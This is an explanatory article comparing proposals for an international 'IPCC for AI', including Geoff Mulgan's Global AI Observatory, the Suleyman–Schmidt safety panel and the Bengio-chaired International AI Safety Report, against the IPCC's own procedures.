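# Geoff Mulgan's Global AI Observatory and the other proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

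## How the IPCC works and why people wanted one for AI

An "IPCC for AI" is an international body that would weigh the evidence on artificial intelligence for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Politicians, researchers and technology executives have called for one since 2018, under various names and with very different designs. In July 2023 Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, and five co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory with six functions, only one of which was an annual report. That October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and others asked for a narrower expert panel on AI safety. Two efforts of roughly this kind now exist. Governments commissioned an international safety report at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the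 UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025.

People compare all of these with the IPCC, often loosely. Most of what is unusual about the IPCC lies in its procedure.

### From outline to approved summary

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. By its own count, it has 195 member governments. It produces scientific assessments, which are reports in which experts weigh the existing evidence on a question for policymakers. It does no research itself. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet describes the assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that the experts may set out what would follow from a given cut in emissions without recommending that cut.

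Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the experts whom governments elect to lead the work) nominate people to draft a report's outline. The governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and settle its scope, schedule and budget. The same three groups nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among them, looking for a range of disciplines and regions and a mix of experienced authors and newcomers, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*.

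Hundreds of unpaid authors write a first draft from the published literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed papers. They can also use government and industry reports, but must check the quality of these themselves. They state how certain each finding is in a fixed vocabulary, so that a word like "likely" means the same thing in every chapter.

Outside experts comment on this draft. The authors revise it, add a first version of a short summary for policymakers, and send the revised draft and the summary to experts and governments at the same time. Governments later comment on the summary once more in writing. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers. The sixth assessment, which finished in 2023, received 206,478 comments in all, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review.

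Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, and approve it by reaching consensus on each sentence. Governments "accept" the underlying chapters as comprehensive and balanced without debating the wording, according to another IPCC (2024) fact sheet. This gives the scientists some protection, because everything in the summary must have a basis in the chapters and be consistent with them. A delegate can press for a softer phrase or a deletion but cannot add a finding from outside the chapters.

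An IPCC assessment cycle lasts five to seven years and produces at least three main reports (on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions) plus a synthesis. In the sixth cycle, two of the main reports ran past 2,000 pages and one past 3,000. The literature has grown even faster than the reports. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites an estimate that IPCC authors drew on 60% of indexed climate studies for the first assessment and about 15% for the sixth. Some of that drop may be because authors can now be more selective, but it also means that nobody can claim to have read all the research.

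The IPCC's early history helps explain its appeal to people worried about AI. When it began, many people doubted that humans were warming the planet. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the science, and two years later they adopted a climate convention. Bremer and Wagner (2025) remark in *A Model at its Limits* that people now forget how uncertain this early success was.

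### Two relatives with different rules

The IPCC is one design among several. The biodiversity body IPBES (the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services), founded in 2012, draws on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as peer-reviewed science. This makes its assessments harder to write, because authors must reconcile kinds of knowledge that have different standards of proof. IPBES modelled the approval of its summaries on the IPCC's line-by-line sessions, and at its first attempt a US objection to the concept of "biocultural diversity" caused controversy. Under the IPBES guide to assessments, the plenary can set up smaller contact groups to rework a summary before governments consider it again.

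The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is older and much smaller. The General Assembly created it in 1955, and it draws its experts from 31 member states and its money from the regular UN budget. Governments have their say through the scientists they nominate. The committee then endorses its own reports, as it did with three of them in November 2020, one on the Fukushima accident, according to the UN Information Service's *UN Scientific Committee Concludes its 67th Session* (2020). There is no separate session in which all the world's governments haggle over a summary. UNSCEAR sets no safety standards either, and leaves that to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted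 for seven decades, though they add that it can be slow to respond to new issues. (Velasco heads AI policy at a UN office, so she is not a distant observer of the AI panel that the same brief discusses.)

### What the climate model takes for granted

The IPCC's procedure works because of certain facts about climate science and climate politics. Four of them matter for AI.

An assessment like the IPCC's needs a large published literature, because its authors can only assess what others have written. By 1988, climate researchers had already worked out the basics of their subject. AI researchers publish plenty of papers, but many appear without peer review, and Velasco and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have. An assessment can report this disagreement, but it cannot produce the kind of agreement that made the 1990 climate report useful.

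The subject also has to change slowly relative to the reporting cycle. Climate science does change, but Bremer and Wagner write that, viewed very broadly, there is "nothing dramatically new" between the physical science reports of the first and sixth assessments, three decades apart. AI capabilities can change within months. The IPCC's current cycle began in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Under every schedule that governments were considering in October 2026, the cycle's first main report would appear in spring 2028. A report on AI with that timetable would describe systems that few people still used.

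Governments need to feel ownership of an assessment's findings. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) explain how this happens at the IPCC in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a study meant to help design a panel on antimicrobial resistance. A ministry that approves an outline, nominates authors and comments on drafts has to learn the science as it goes, and by the end it has a stake in the findings. It can also use them in negotiations under the climate convention, which the IPCC's reports inform. In 2023 AI had no such convention, and so no standing global negotiation in which governments could use a report.

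Last, the evidence must not be held by a few firms. Climate scientists work mostly in universities and public laboratories, and they publish their measurements. Much of the evidence one would want about AI, such as test results and usage data, is proprietary, and companies need not publish it. Velasco and colleagues say that earlier panels never fully confronted this problem. A panel can include company scientists, who bring both knowledge and conflicts of interest, or it can exclude them and rely on what the companies choose to release.

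Of the four, the pace of change looks the easiest to design around, since a panel can report more often. Access to company evidence is harder, because careful procedures do not give a panel the right to see a company's data.

### What scholars of the IPCC criticise

The most familiar complaint about the IPCC is that it is slow. Since 2024, governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Some want all three in time for the "global stocktake" of late 2028, the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and on emissions cuts published afterwards. One reason to publish later is that the authors were in place only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline leaves them less than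 three years, as Bomzan (2026) points out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. Governments left the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa without agreeing on a timetable or a budget.

On 4 December 2026, a resumed online session agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By that reckoning, the 2028 date can no longer be met. The dispute does not concern any scientific finding. Governments own the report and therefore control its schedule, and some of them would prefer to publish it later.

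Critics also object to line-by-line approval. Hughes and colleagues call it the most politically charged part of the process, in which governments have had passages reworded and whole sections removed. Participation is uneven. About 120 of the 195 members attend, and around 40 take an active part. Some delegates from poorer countries, who travel on IPCC funds, may have to leave before the end if a session overruns. At an approval session in 1995, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay progress. The IPCC afterwards restricted what such groups could do in the room.

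The physical scientists whom Bremer and Wagner interviewed tended to defend the procedure, arguing that attempts to water down the summary fail because it is tied to the chapters. But some participants in the roundtables that Hughes and colleagues held thought that government approval of the outline and government review of the drafts would create enough buy-in, and that the authors could then decide the final text. Anyone designing a panel for AI could therefore adopt the early steps of the IPCC procedure and leave out final government approval.

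Bremer and Wagner also describe the IPCC as cautious. Its authors prioritise findings with a high degree of certainty, and they leave out the extreme results when they summarise many climate models. This makes the reports hard to attack but risks understating the danger. Such caution could do more harm in AI, where much of the argument concerns outcomes that are unlikely but very bad.

There is also a gap between the IPCC's reports and what governments do about them. Bruce Glavovic and colleagues argued in 2022 that the "social contract" between climate science and society had broken, because ever firmer evidence had not brought adequate action. Others replied that the contract was being renegotiated. Several of the contributors whom Bremer and Wagner interviewed felt torn over the rule against prescribing policy, which gives the IPCC its authority but also stops authors from saying which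 action their findings point to. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine people, most of them senior and based in Europe, so their study shows that some senior contributors are frustrated, but not how common the frustration is. It would be unfair to blame the IPCC for emissions, but a panel on AI could likewise do everything right and still change very little.

Governments can also give up this ownership. In the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (January 2026), President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from both the IPCC and IPBES. A US absence would hurt an AI body even more, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

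### The calls for an AI version, 2018 to 2023

The idea of an IPCC for AI predates ChatGPT. In December 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which President Emmanuel Macron of France explicitly modelled on the IPCC. The United States stayed out at first because it feared the panel would lead to heavy regulation, but it had joined by June 2020, when the body started work with 15 founding members and a new name, the Global Partnership on AI. The work had also changed. The partnership's expert groups ran practical projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and it never produced a regular worldwide assessment. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already hosted its secretariat.

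Interest returned after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues published a comment in *Nature*, *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms of digital tech*. It covered digital technology as a whole, including AI.

Mulgan's group published its plan for an observatory in early July 2023. Within days, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlined four possible international bodies, including a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that the world needed a counterpart of the IPCC for AI, and that it should include technology companies as well as scientists and independent experts. The IPCC has never given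 industry such a role, and she presumably proposed one for technology companies because they have the evidence.

In October, the busiest month, Suleyman, Schmidt and their co-signatories proposed their safety panel. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC, and the same day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched a 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI. A week later the governments at Bletchley backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In December the UN advisory body published its interim report, which listed as the first function of international AI governance a regular expert assessment of where AI is heading.

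## Mulgan's Global AI Observatory, function by function

Geoff Mulgan worked in the British government from 1997 to 2004, where he directed the Strategy Unit and headed policy in the prime minister's office, and later ran the innovation foundation Nesta, according to the OECD speaker biography *Geoff Mulgan*. He is a professor at University College London in collective intelligence, the study of how large groups can pool what they know. His co-authors have similar interests. Thomas Malone directs MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth came to the group from the Collective Intelligence Project, Lewis Hammond from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Joshua Tan from the Metagovernance Project.

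The proposal exists in three versions. Mulgan and Siddarth described an observatory with six functions in the magazine Noema, in an essay that Noema's author page, *Geoff Mulgan*, dates to 29 June 2023. The fullest version, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues' *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, has the same six functions. All six authors published it on 6 July 2023 with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit in New York. A shorter version on the website of MIT's business school, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues' *The world needs a global AI observatory*, has only four functions.

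The MIT text is undated. It may be the "first version" that the Noema essay thanks the group for working on, since it describes the White House's AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, as recent. It could also be a later abridgement. Either way, it leaves out the shared data on spending, the model laws and the rules on access to AI models. The last two are the parts of the plan that go furthest beyond gathering facts.

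### A database of incidents

The observatory would first set up a global database of AI incidents in a standard format. Each entry would record what a system was for, how people used it, what happened, and some details of how its developer trained and tested it. Mulgan and colleagues give the example of AI helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. Mulgan and Siddarth add a more ordinary case, the misuse of an algorithm for welfare payments in Rotterdam. Both texts also suggest that common records would make governments less likely to misread each other in an arms race over AI.

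In a later interview, Carnegie Council's *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder, con Geoff Mulgan* (2024), Mulgan compared the database to incident reporting in aviation. Airlines log and share near misses as well as accidents, and he credits this practice with making flying much safer.

The closest equivalent today is the OECD's incident monitor, which finds AI incidents in news reports. In 2025 the OECD added *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, a voluntary template for what a report should contain. Together these cover much of what Mulgan's group asked for, but they don't capture near misses that companies keep private, since those never reach the news. In aviation, reports of such near misses matter most.

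The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. The Act also sets incident duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, but a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Reports to European regulators also do not enter a database that a ministry in Kenya, for example, could search.

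*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, still lists common standards for incident reporting among the jobs for a future international agency. The proposal from Mulgan's group also has no rule about who may read which entries, although a detailed public entry about an AI-designed pathogen might help someone else make a similar pathogen.

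### A registry of important systems

The second function is a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. The proposal would select systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them, and the stakes. These measures can rank systems differently. A video recommendation engine takes up billions of hours at low stakes per hour, while a program that flags welfare fraud may affect only a few thousand people but ruin some of them. The proposal does not specify how to weigh the measures against each other.

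They also wanted the observatory to set rules for access to models so that outsiders could examine them. In 2023 they cited Singapore, which they said already had a registry, and British plans for one.

No global registry exists. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, but most entries have yet to be made because of the postponement. It also selects systems differently, because the AI Act classifies them as high-risk by purpose, regardless of how many people use them. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users therefore need not appear. The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms that government bodies use, and China makes companies file details of some recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator. These national tools serve different purposes, and combining them would not produce the list that Mulgan's group had in mind.

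### Shared data on spending and use

The third function, which may be the most useful, would be to assemble basic facts about AI, such as who spends how much, where, in which fields and on which applications. The authors acknowledged that many sources already existed, but said that nobody had brought them together in an accessible form and that much about investment remained opaque.

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics on AI, comes closest to performing this function, and it already existed in 2023. Comparable numbers are still hard to find. Chatham House, a British think tank, compares China's AI investment, which was expected to reach $98 billion in 2025, with $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. The Chinese figure apparently includes public money, which the American one leaves out, so the comparison reveals little about the true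 gap. A common definition would fix this, and an observatory could supply one without legal powers.

The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns...* (2026). To plan, a government also needs the data series behind that figure, updated regularly.

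### Working groups on impacts

Fourth, working groups would study the effects of AI on areas such as labour markets, education, media and healthcare. They would gather and interpret data and make forecasts, for example of how large language models will affect jobs and skills. They would assess benefits, such as the economic value that AI products create, as well as harms, such as the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation.

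The UN panel covers much of the same subject matter. Its preliminary report has findings in seven domains, including health, education, the economy, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the panel works from existing research, while Mulgan's groups would also have collected data.

That difference matters most where there is little research. Researchers have argued for years about how much social media harms mental health, even though they have far more data on it than anyone has on chatbots. A standing group could start the measurements early, though it could not end such an argument by publishing a metric.

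### Model laws

The fifth function is help with regulation. The observatory would offer governments policy options, and possibly model laws and rules that they could adapt. The authors cite as precedents the International Atomic Energy Agency and Co-Develop, which promotes digital public infrastructure. In the Carnegie Council interview, Mulgan said this help was necessary because only a handful of the world's about 200 governments have any deep capacity in AI, and the rest need someone to provide drafts.

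This function has the weakest counterpart in 2026. UNESCO helps individual states put its AI principles into practice and, by Mulgan's account, the OECD has done a little drafting, but no international body maintains a set of model AI laws. Similar ideas keep appearing but are still only proposals. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests common baselines for disclosure, and the Singapore essay proposes an agency to help governments build regulatory capacity.

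### An annual report with forecasts

The last function is the annual report, the only one that most people associate with an "IPCC for AI". It would analyse the state of AI, set out choices for governments, and include a rolling programme of predictions and scenarios, mainly about technologies likely to reach the market within two to three years. The report was meant to build on the AI Index.

The world already has more reports of this kind than Mulgan's group asked for. Besides the AI Index, these include the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second full edition came out in February 2026, and the UN panel will report yearly. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has its own series, which includes *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Forecasting is less well covered. The AI Index mostly measures the past year, and a minister who has to decide about schools or benefits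 would get more from a dated prediction that someone later checks. The two-to-three-year window was a sensible choice because it is long enough to be useful to a legislature and short enough for people to hold the forecasters to account.

### Working methods

Mulgan and his co-authors wanted the observatory to work far faster than the IPCC, assessing new developments quickly and revising its findings as it went along. They also wanted it to use "collective intelligence methods" to involve thousands of scientists and citizens, which they considered essential for noticing new AI capabilities as they appear.

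The case for this is that users often discover what a model can do before researchers write it up, so a body that waits for papers will be late. But somebody has to sort the contributions. IPCC assessments take years partly because the panel also hears from thousands of people and has to answer them. Mulgan's group does not explain how the observatory would take in such a wide range of contributions without the same delay, although at least three of its six members work on this problem.

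The plan also includes rewards for whistleblowers, like those the US government offers. This is the only part of the plan aimed directly at what companies keep secret. In the best-known American scheme, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. An observatory would collect no penalties, so it would need another source of money, which the proposal does not identify. The proposal also does not cover how to protect an engineer who had broken a confidentiality agreement.

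Member organisations would nominate the experts, as they do at the IPCC, with attention to discipline, region and conflicts of interest. The members would include scientific bodies and universities as well as governments. The Safety Report now has a similar arrangement. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, while the independent experts kept full discretion over the content.

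Nomination by members also slows things down. *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that representative bodies which seek consensus are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies". The paper is criticizing the UN panel, but the objection applies at least as much to an observatory meant to have both IPCC-style legitimacy and quick assessments. It has less force against the first three functions, since logging an incident, for example, doesn't require consensus among nations.

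### Facts, rules and who decides

Mulgan and colleagues say that the observatory should focus on "facts and analysis more than prescription", and leave prescription to governments. Yet two of their proposals are prescriptive to some degree. A model law is a recommendation, even if governments are free to change it. Someone must decide whether the draft bans live facial recognition or only requires a permit, and evidence alone can't settle that. Mulgan and colleagues could reply that the observatory would offer several drafts and explain the trade-offs, as the phrase "options for regulation" suggests. That would keep it close to the IPCC's rule of informing policy without prescribing it.

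Rules on access to models are harder to reconcile with that rule. If companies had to follow them, the observatory would be a regulator. If companies could ignore them, the registry would contain only what companies chose to disclose, which is roughly the situation the observatory is meant to change. The observatory could also lose the goodwill it needs for its other work in a dispute over access. It would be cleaner for governments to make the access rules and the observatory to use them.

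Mulgan's group also doesn't say who would approve the observatory's annual report. Line-by-line approval by governments slows the IPCC down but gives them a stake in the result. The group wants the observatory to work closely with governments and to have legitimacy comparable to the IPCC's. The omission matters because without government approval, the observatory could be quick but would have to earn its authority in some other way. Mulgan and Siddarth seem to accept this when they write that much of its legitimacy would come from the quality of its work.

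### Host, money and legal basis

None of the three versions specifies a host, a budget or a legal basis. In an interview published by Carnegie Council in January 2024, Mulgan said the observatory would not need much money and hoped the G20 might take it up under Brazil's presidency that year. An annual report by unpaid experts would cost little, but paying staff to check a database and keep a registry current, and paying rewards to informants, would cost a good deal more.

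Carnegie Council itself had published some answers in *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* on 5 July 2023, the day before the full proposal. The framework grew out of two expert workshops. Mulgan took part, though participants did not necessarily endorse the result. One of its five components is a Global AI Observatory. Under the framework, an existing neutral organisation could run the observatory at first, together with other non-profit technical bodies, since a new global body would take time to set up.

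The Carnegie Council observatory would keep four registries, covering adverse incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and deployment history of AI systems, and the provenance of data, code and models. The testing and deployment registry would let countries that cannot afford to evaluate systems themselves look up what happened elsewhere. Reports would appear as close to real time as possible.

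The framework also puts enforcement in a separate body with limited powers, which might develop within the UN system. This removes much of the conflict between recording facts and enforcing rules, since the people who record what an AI system did would not punish its maker. The separation is incomplete, because the observatory's reports would help others judge whether a system complies with agreed standards, and companies would know that when deciding what to hand over.

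In a follow-up paper, *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that only the enforcement body requires a treaty. They say the observatory would benefit from a treaty, or at least a resolution, but could start under "soft law", meaning non-binding norms and standards. They take no position on whether it should be part of the UN, as long as it represents the whole world. They adopt the six functions almost unchanged and add interim reports during the year.

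Wallach and colleagues write that the observatory's structure and a roadmap still have to be developed. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it is difficult to build enough trust for people to share information, but they set the matter aside as part of their broader project. A soft-law observatory could start immediately with public information, but it would need that trust to get the details of training and testing that Mulgan's group wanted in each incident report. Those details mostly belong to companies, and soft law does not oblige companies to share them.

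### Mulgan's doubts about everyone else

Mulgan argues for a new body partly because he has a low opinion of the existing players. He and Siddarth write that the large companies want to control the agenda and favour rules that would apply only to the main incumbents, that the leading technologists have little practical to say, and that international gatherings produce "vague hand-wringing". They add that the UN has set up many committees and panels on digital technology, "often with grand titles, but generally with little effect".

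He returned to the companies in *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, a Global Brief article from around November 2023. He compared letting industry set the agenda on AI, as he thought the British government had, to asking the oil industry to shape climate policy. Scientists had "not proven very good at governance" either, he wrote, citing the open letter that demanded a six-month pause in training the most powerful models without saying how to bring one about. He proposed a division of labour like the one in climate policy, in which scientists analyse and politicians decide.

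The full proposal also complains that "wild claims of existential risk" had distracted politicians and the media. In Global Brief, Mulgan granted that the longer-term risks were important, but said that people had often talked them up deliberately to keep governments from acting in the present. He gave no evidence of that intent. The complaint also fits badly with the proposal's own examples, which begin with AI-made pathogens and end with "out-of-control AI", and it has looked weaker since. When the UN panel released its report in July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, Xinhua reported. Still, Mulgan had a reasonable point about proportion, because welfare algorithms had already hurt people and a summit about future systems did nothing to help them.

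Mulgan and his co-authors thought the greatest danger was "multiple unconnected efforts, none of which achieve sufficient traction". *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new institutions. The observatory was another proposal for a new institution, and people confused its name with that of the OECD's existing AI Policy Observatory. Wallach and colleagues suggested that a different name might be better.

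Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment (a different organisation from Carnegie Council), argued that several complementary efforts were necessary because no single one could meet all the demands on it. Two years later, Tech Policy Press's *AI will affect everyone's future. Its governance can't belong to a few* criticised the main scientific efforts for "largely moving in isolation".

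Both sides have a point, depending on the function. A government can read two reports on the same evidence and check one against the other. But two incident databases with different definitions are worse than one, because nobody can combine their numbers. Mulgan's warning is therefore strongest for the databases and the registry, which are also the functions governments have done least to build together.

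### Since 2023

There is little sign that governments took up the observatory itself. Carnegie Council notes that Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of a UN University research centre, referred to it in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*, but that does not show it had influence. The Geneva Observer's *What Global AI Governance Must Do* calls for "an analytical observatory" of AI's effects on society, but nothing shows that the idea came from Mulgan.

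Mulgan moved on to the design of public institutions in general and co-founded The Institutional Architecture Lab, which advises governments and foundations on it. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report. In September 2026, he and his co-founder Juha Leppanen wrote in Philea's *The trouble with our institutions* that the world faces powerful AI businesses with "very weak or non-existent institutions to protect the public interest". They mention neither the panel nor the report. Perhaps Mulgan does not count them as such institutions, since both assess evidence and neither can compel companies to act, but the same would have been true of most of his observatory.

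## The Suleyman–Schmidt panel and the Bengio report

Three months after Mulgan's group proposed a body with six functions, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed one whose only function was to inform politicians about AI. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), which they wrote for the *Financial Times* of 19 October, argued that politicians were about to regulate a technology they did not understand. An International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would tell them which AI models existed, what those models could do, who was deploying them, and where the technology might be in three years. They offered the panel as a practical result for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two weeks later.

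Five more people had joined them by 27 October: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; the historian Philip Zelikow; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out seven design principles. The panel would (1) include experts from around the world, (2) draw them from companies, universities, governments and civil society, (3) cover only safety and security, (4) protect companies' intellectual property, (5) have no power to regulate or make policy, (6) develop internationally recognised benchmarks for tracking AI, and (7) have stable funding, so that no funder could influence its analysis.

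### Impartiality by doing less

Suleyman and Schmidt thought the panel would stay impartial if it had a limited role. A body that does its own research has results to defend, and one that proposes policies has a reason to prefer evidence that supports them. Like the IPCC, IPAIS would do neither. Computer scientists and other researchers would run it, rather than diplomats or political appointees who answer to a government.

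This reasoning works better for the climate than for AI, where much of the research comes from the companies whose products the panel would assess. The panel would have no research results of its own to defend, but its assessments would still reflect any bias in the companies' results.

The proposal also leaves out the approval sessions that help give governments a stake in the IPCC's findings. Suleyman and Schmidt did not say why governments would trust a panel they did not control, and the Carnegie text lists "broad international buy-in" among the questions for later discussion.

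The plan also doesn't quite keep to its own limits. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to help produce metrics where none existed, which is hard to do without some original research. They also wanted it to keep track of policy solutions, and they described it as a purely fact-finding exercise only "initially". Even the panel's choice of benchmarks would tell governments which problems to worry about, for example if it measured how well models could hack but not whether they discriminated against job applicants.

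IPAIS would have covered only safety and security, a much narrower scope than the Observatory's. It would probably have excluded the Rotterdam welfare algorithm that Mulgan and Siddarth used as an example. But it would have been cheaper and quicker to start. The two plans overlap in one place, since a panel that reports which models exist and who is deploying them would need something like the Observatory's registry.

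### The objection to the authors

Norman Lewis, in *AI hysteria is out of control* in the online magazine Spiked, objected that the experts were themselves causing the alarm. An IPCC for AI would "institutionalise a technocratic and fear-ridden narrative", he wrote, and move the argument from public debate into private talks between technology companies and officials. He thought this would lead to licences for advanced AI that protected the existing tech giants. As evidence of the companies' influence, he cited a Politico report that an organisation with ties to leading AI firms was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, US agencies and think tanks.

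Lewis was wrong to write that the panel would regulate AI, which the proposal's authors had ruled out. His assurance that AI was "a million miles away" from acting on its own also looks wrong now. But the worry about conflicts of interest does not depend on his view of the technology. Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection at the time, Schmidt had invested in it, and Amodei ran Anthropic. The panel would have assessed their products, partly on evidence they supplied.

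They stood to gain in two opposite ways. Frightening findings could lead to licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford, as Lewis feared. Or the call to understand AI before "over-regulating" it could delay any rules. The panel would therefore have needed strong rules on conflicts of interest, though neither possibility shows bad faith, and people who build AI do know things about it that others don't.

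The proposed panel would have independent funding, a mixture of experts and no regulatory power. These are reasonable answers to the fear that companies would buy its conclusions or use it to write the rules. But the published summary has no rule on disclosing interests and does not say who would choose the experts. The principle headed "Impartial" is about protecting intellectual property so that companies feel comfortable sharing information, which would reassure the companies more than their critics. Governments would still make the decisions, which could be a defence against the charge of technocracy, but the public would have no part in the panel's work, whereas Mulgan's group wanted to involve citizens.

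### What Britain had already planned

Nobody set up IPAIS under that name. The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley closely resembles it, but the dates make it unlikely that the idea came from the *Financial Times* article. On the day the article appeared, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Britain had already proposed an annual "state of the science" report on AI safety. An international panel of academics, with each country nominating its own experts, would write it by summarising existing research. The plan was in papers that accompanied a draft summit communiqué of 16 October. British officials could have discussed the idea privately with Suleyman or Schmidt before then, but that is a guess.

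The IPCC's influence is better documented. Sunak (2023) acknowledged it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the IPCC had inspired the report, but that officials were "slightly careful about the analogy" because it did not fit in some ways, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

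On 2 November 2023, the UK government said in its statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and would provide the secretariat. The statement lists 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU as represented at the summit. They agreed to support a summary of existing research that made no recommendations. New Zealand joined later, bringing the number of countries to 30.

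### Who writes and who advises

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules in February 2024. Each participating country nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts but does not write them. Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and he has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

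Bengio and the secretariat must try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides, and panel members who still disagree after reading a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative used this option in the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative" (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). At the IPCC, a delegate with the same complaint could have held up the summary until the wording changed.

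The writers may use work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review, but they must cite only "high-quality sources", a phrase the rules do not define. The rules also require openness about the contributors' interests, which the IPAIS summary did not require.

Clifford had expected governments to nominate mostly academics from outside government, but roughly half of the first panel's 32 members worked for governments, public agencies or international bodies. The American member came from the Commerce Department, and the Japanese member worked for Sony. Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted to keep political appointees away from the work. Some served on this panel as advisers, but the researchers kept control of the text.

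### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, just before the next summit, in Seoul. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) credits 75 experts, including the nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. It describes large disagreements, for instance over whether progress will slow or become extremely rapid.

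The first full report was due under the rules in the last quarter of 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025. It had a shorter name, the *International AI Safety Report*, and about 100 experts worked on it. The OECD had joined, bringing the number of countries and intergovernmental organisations with nominees to 33 (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Britain would keep the secretariat until the participants agreed on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's page for the report (2025).

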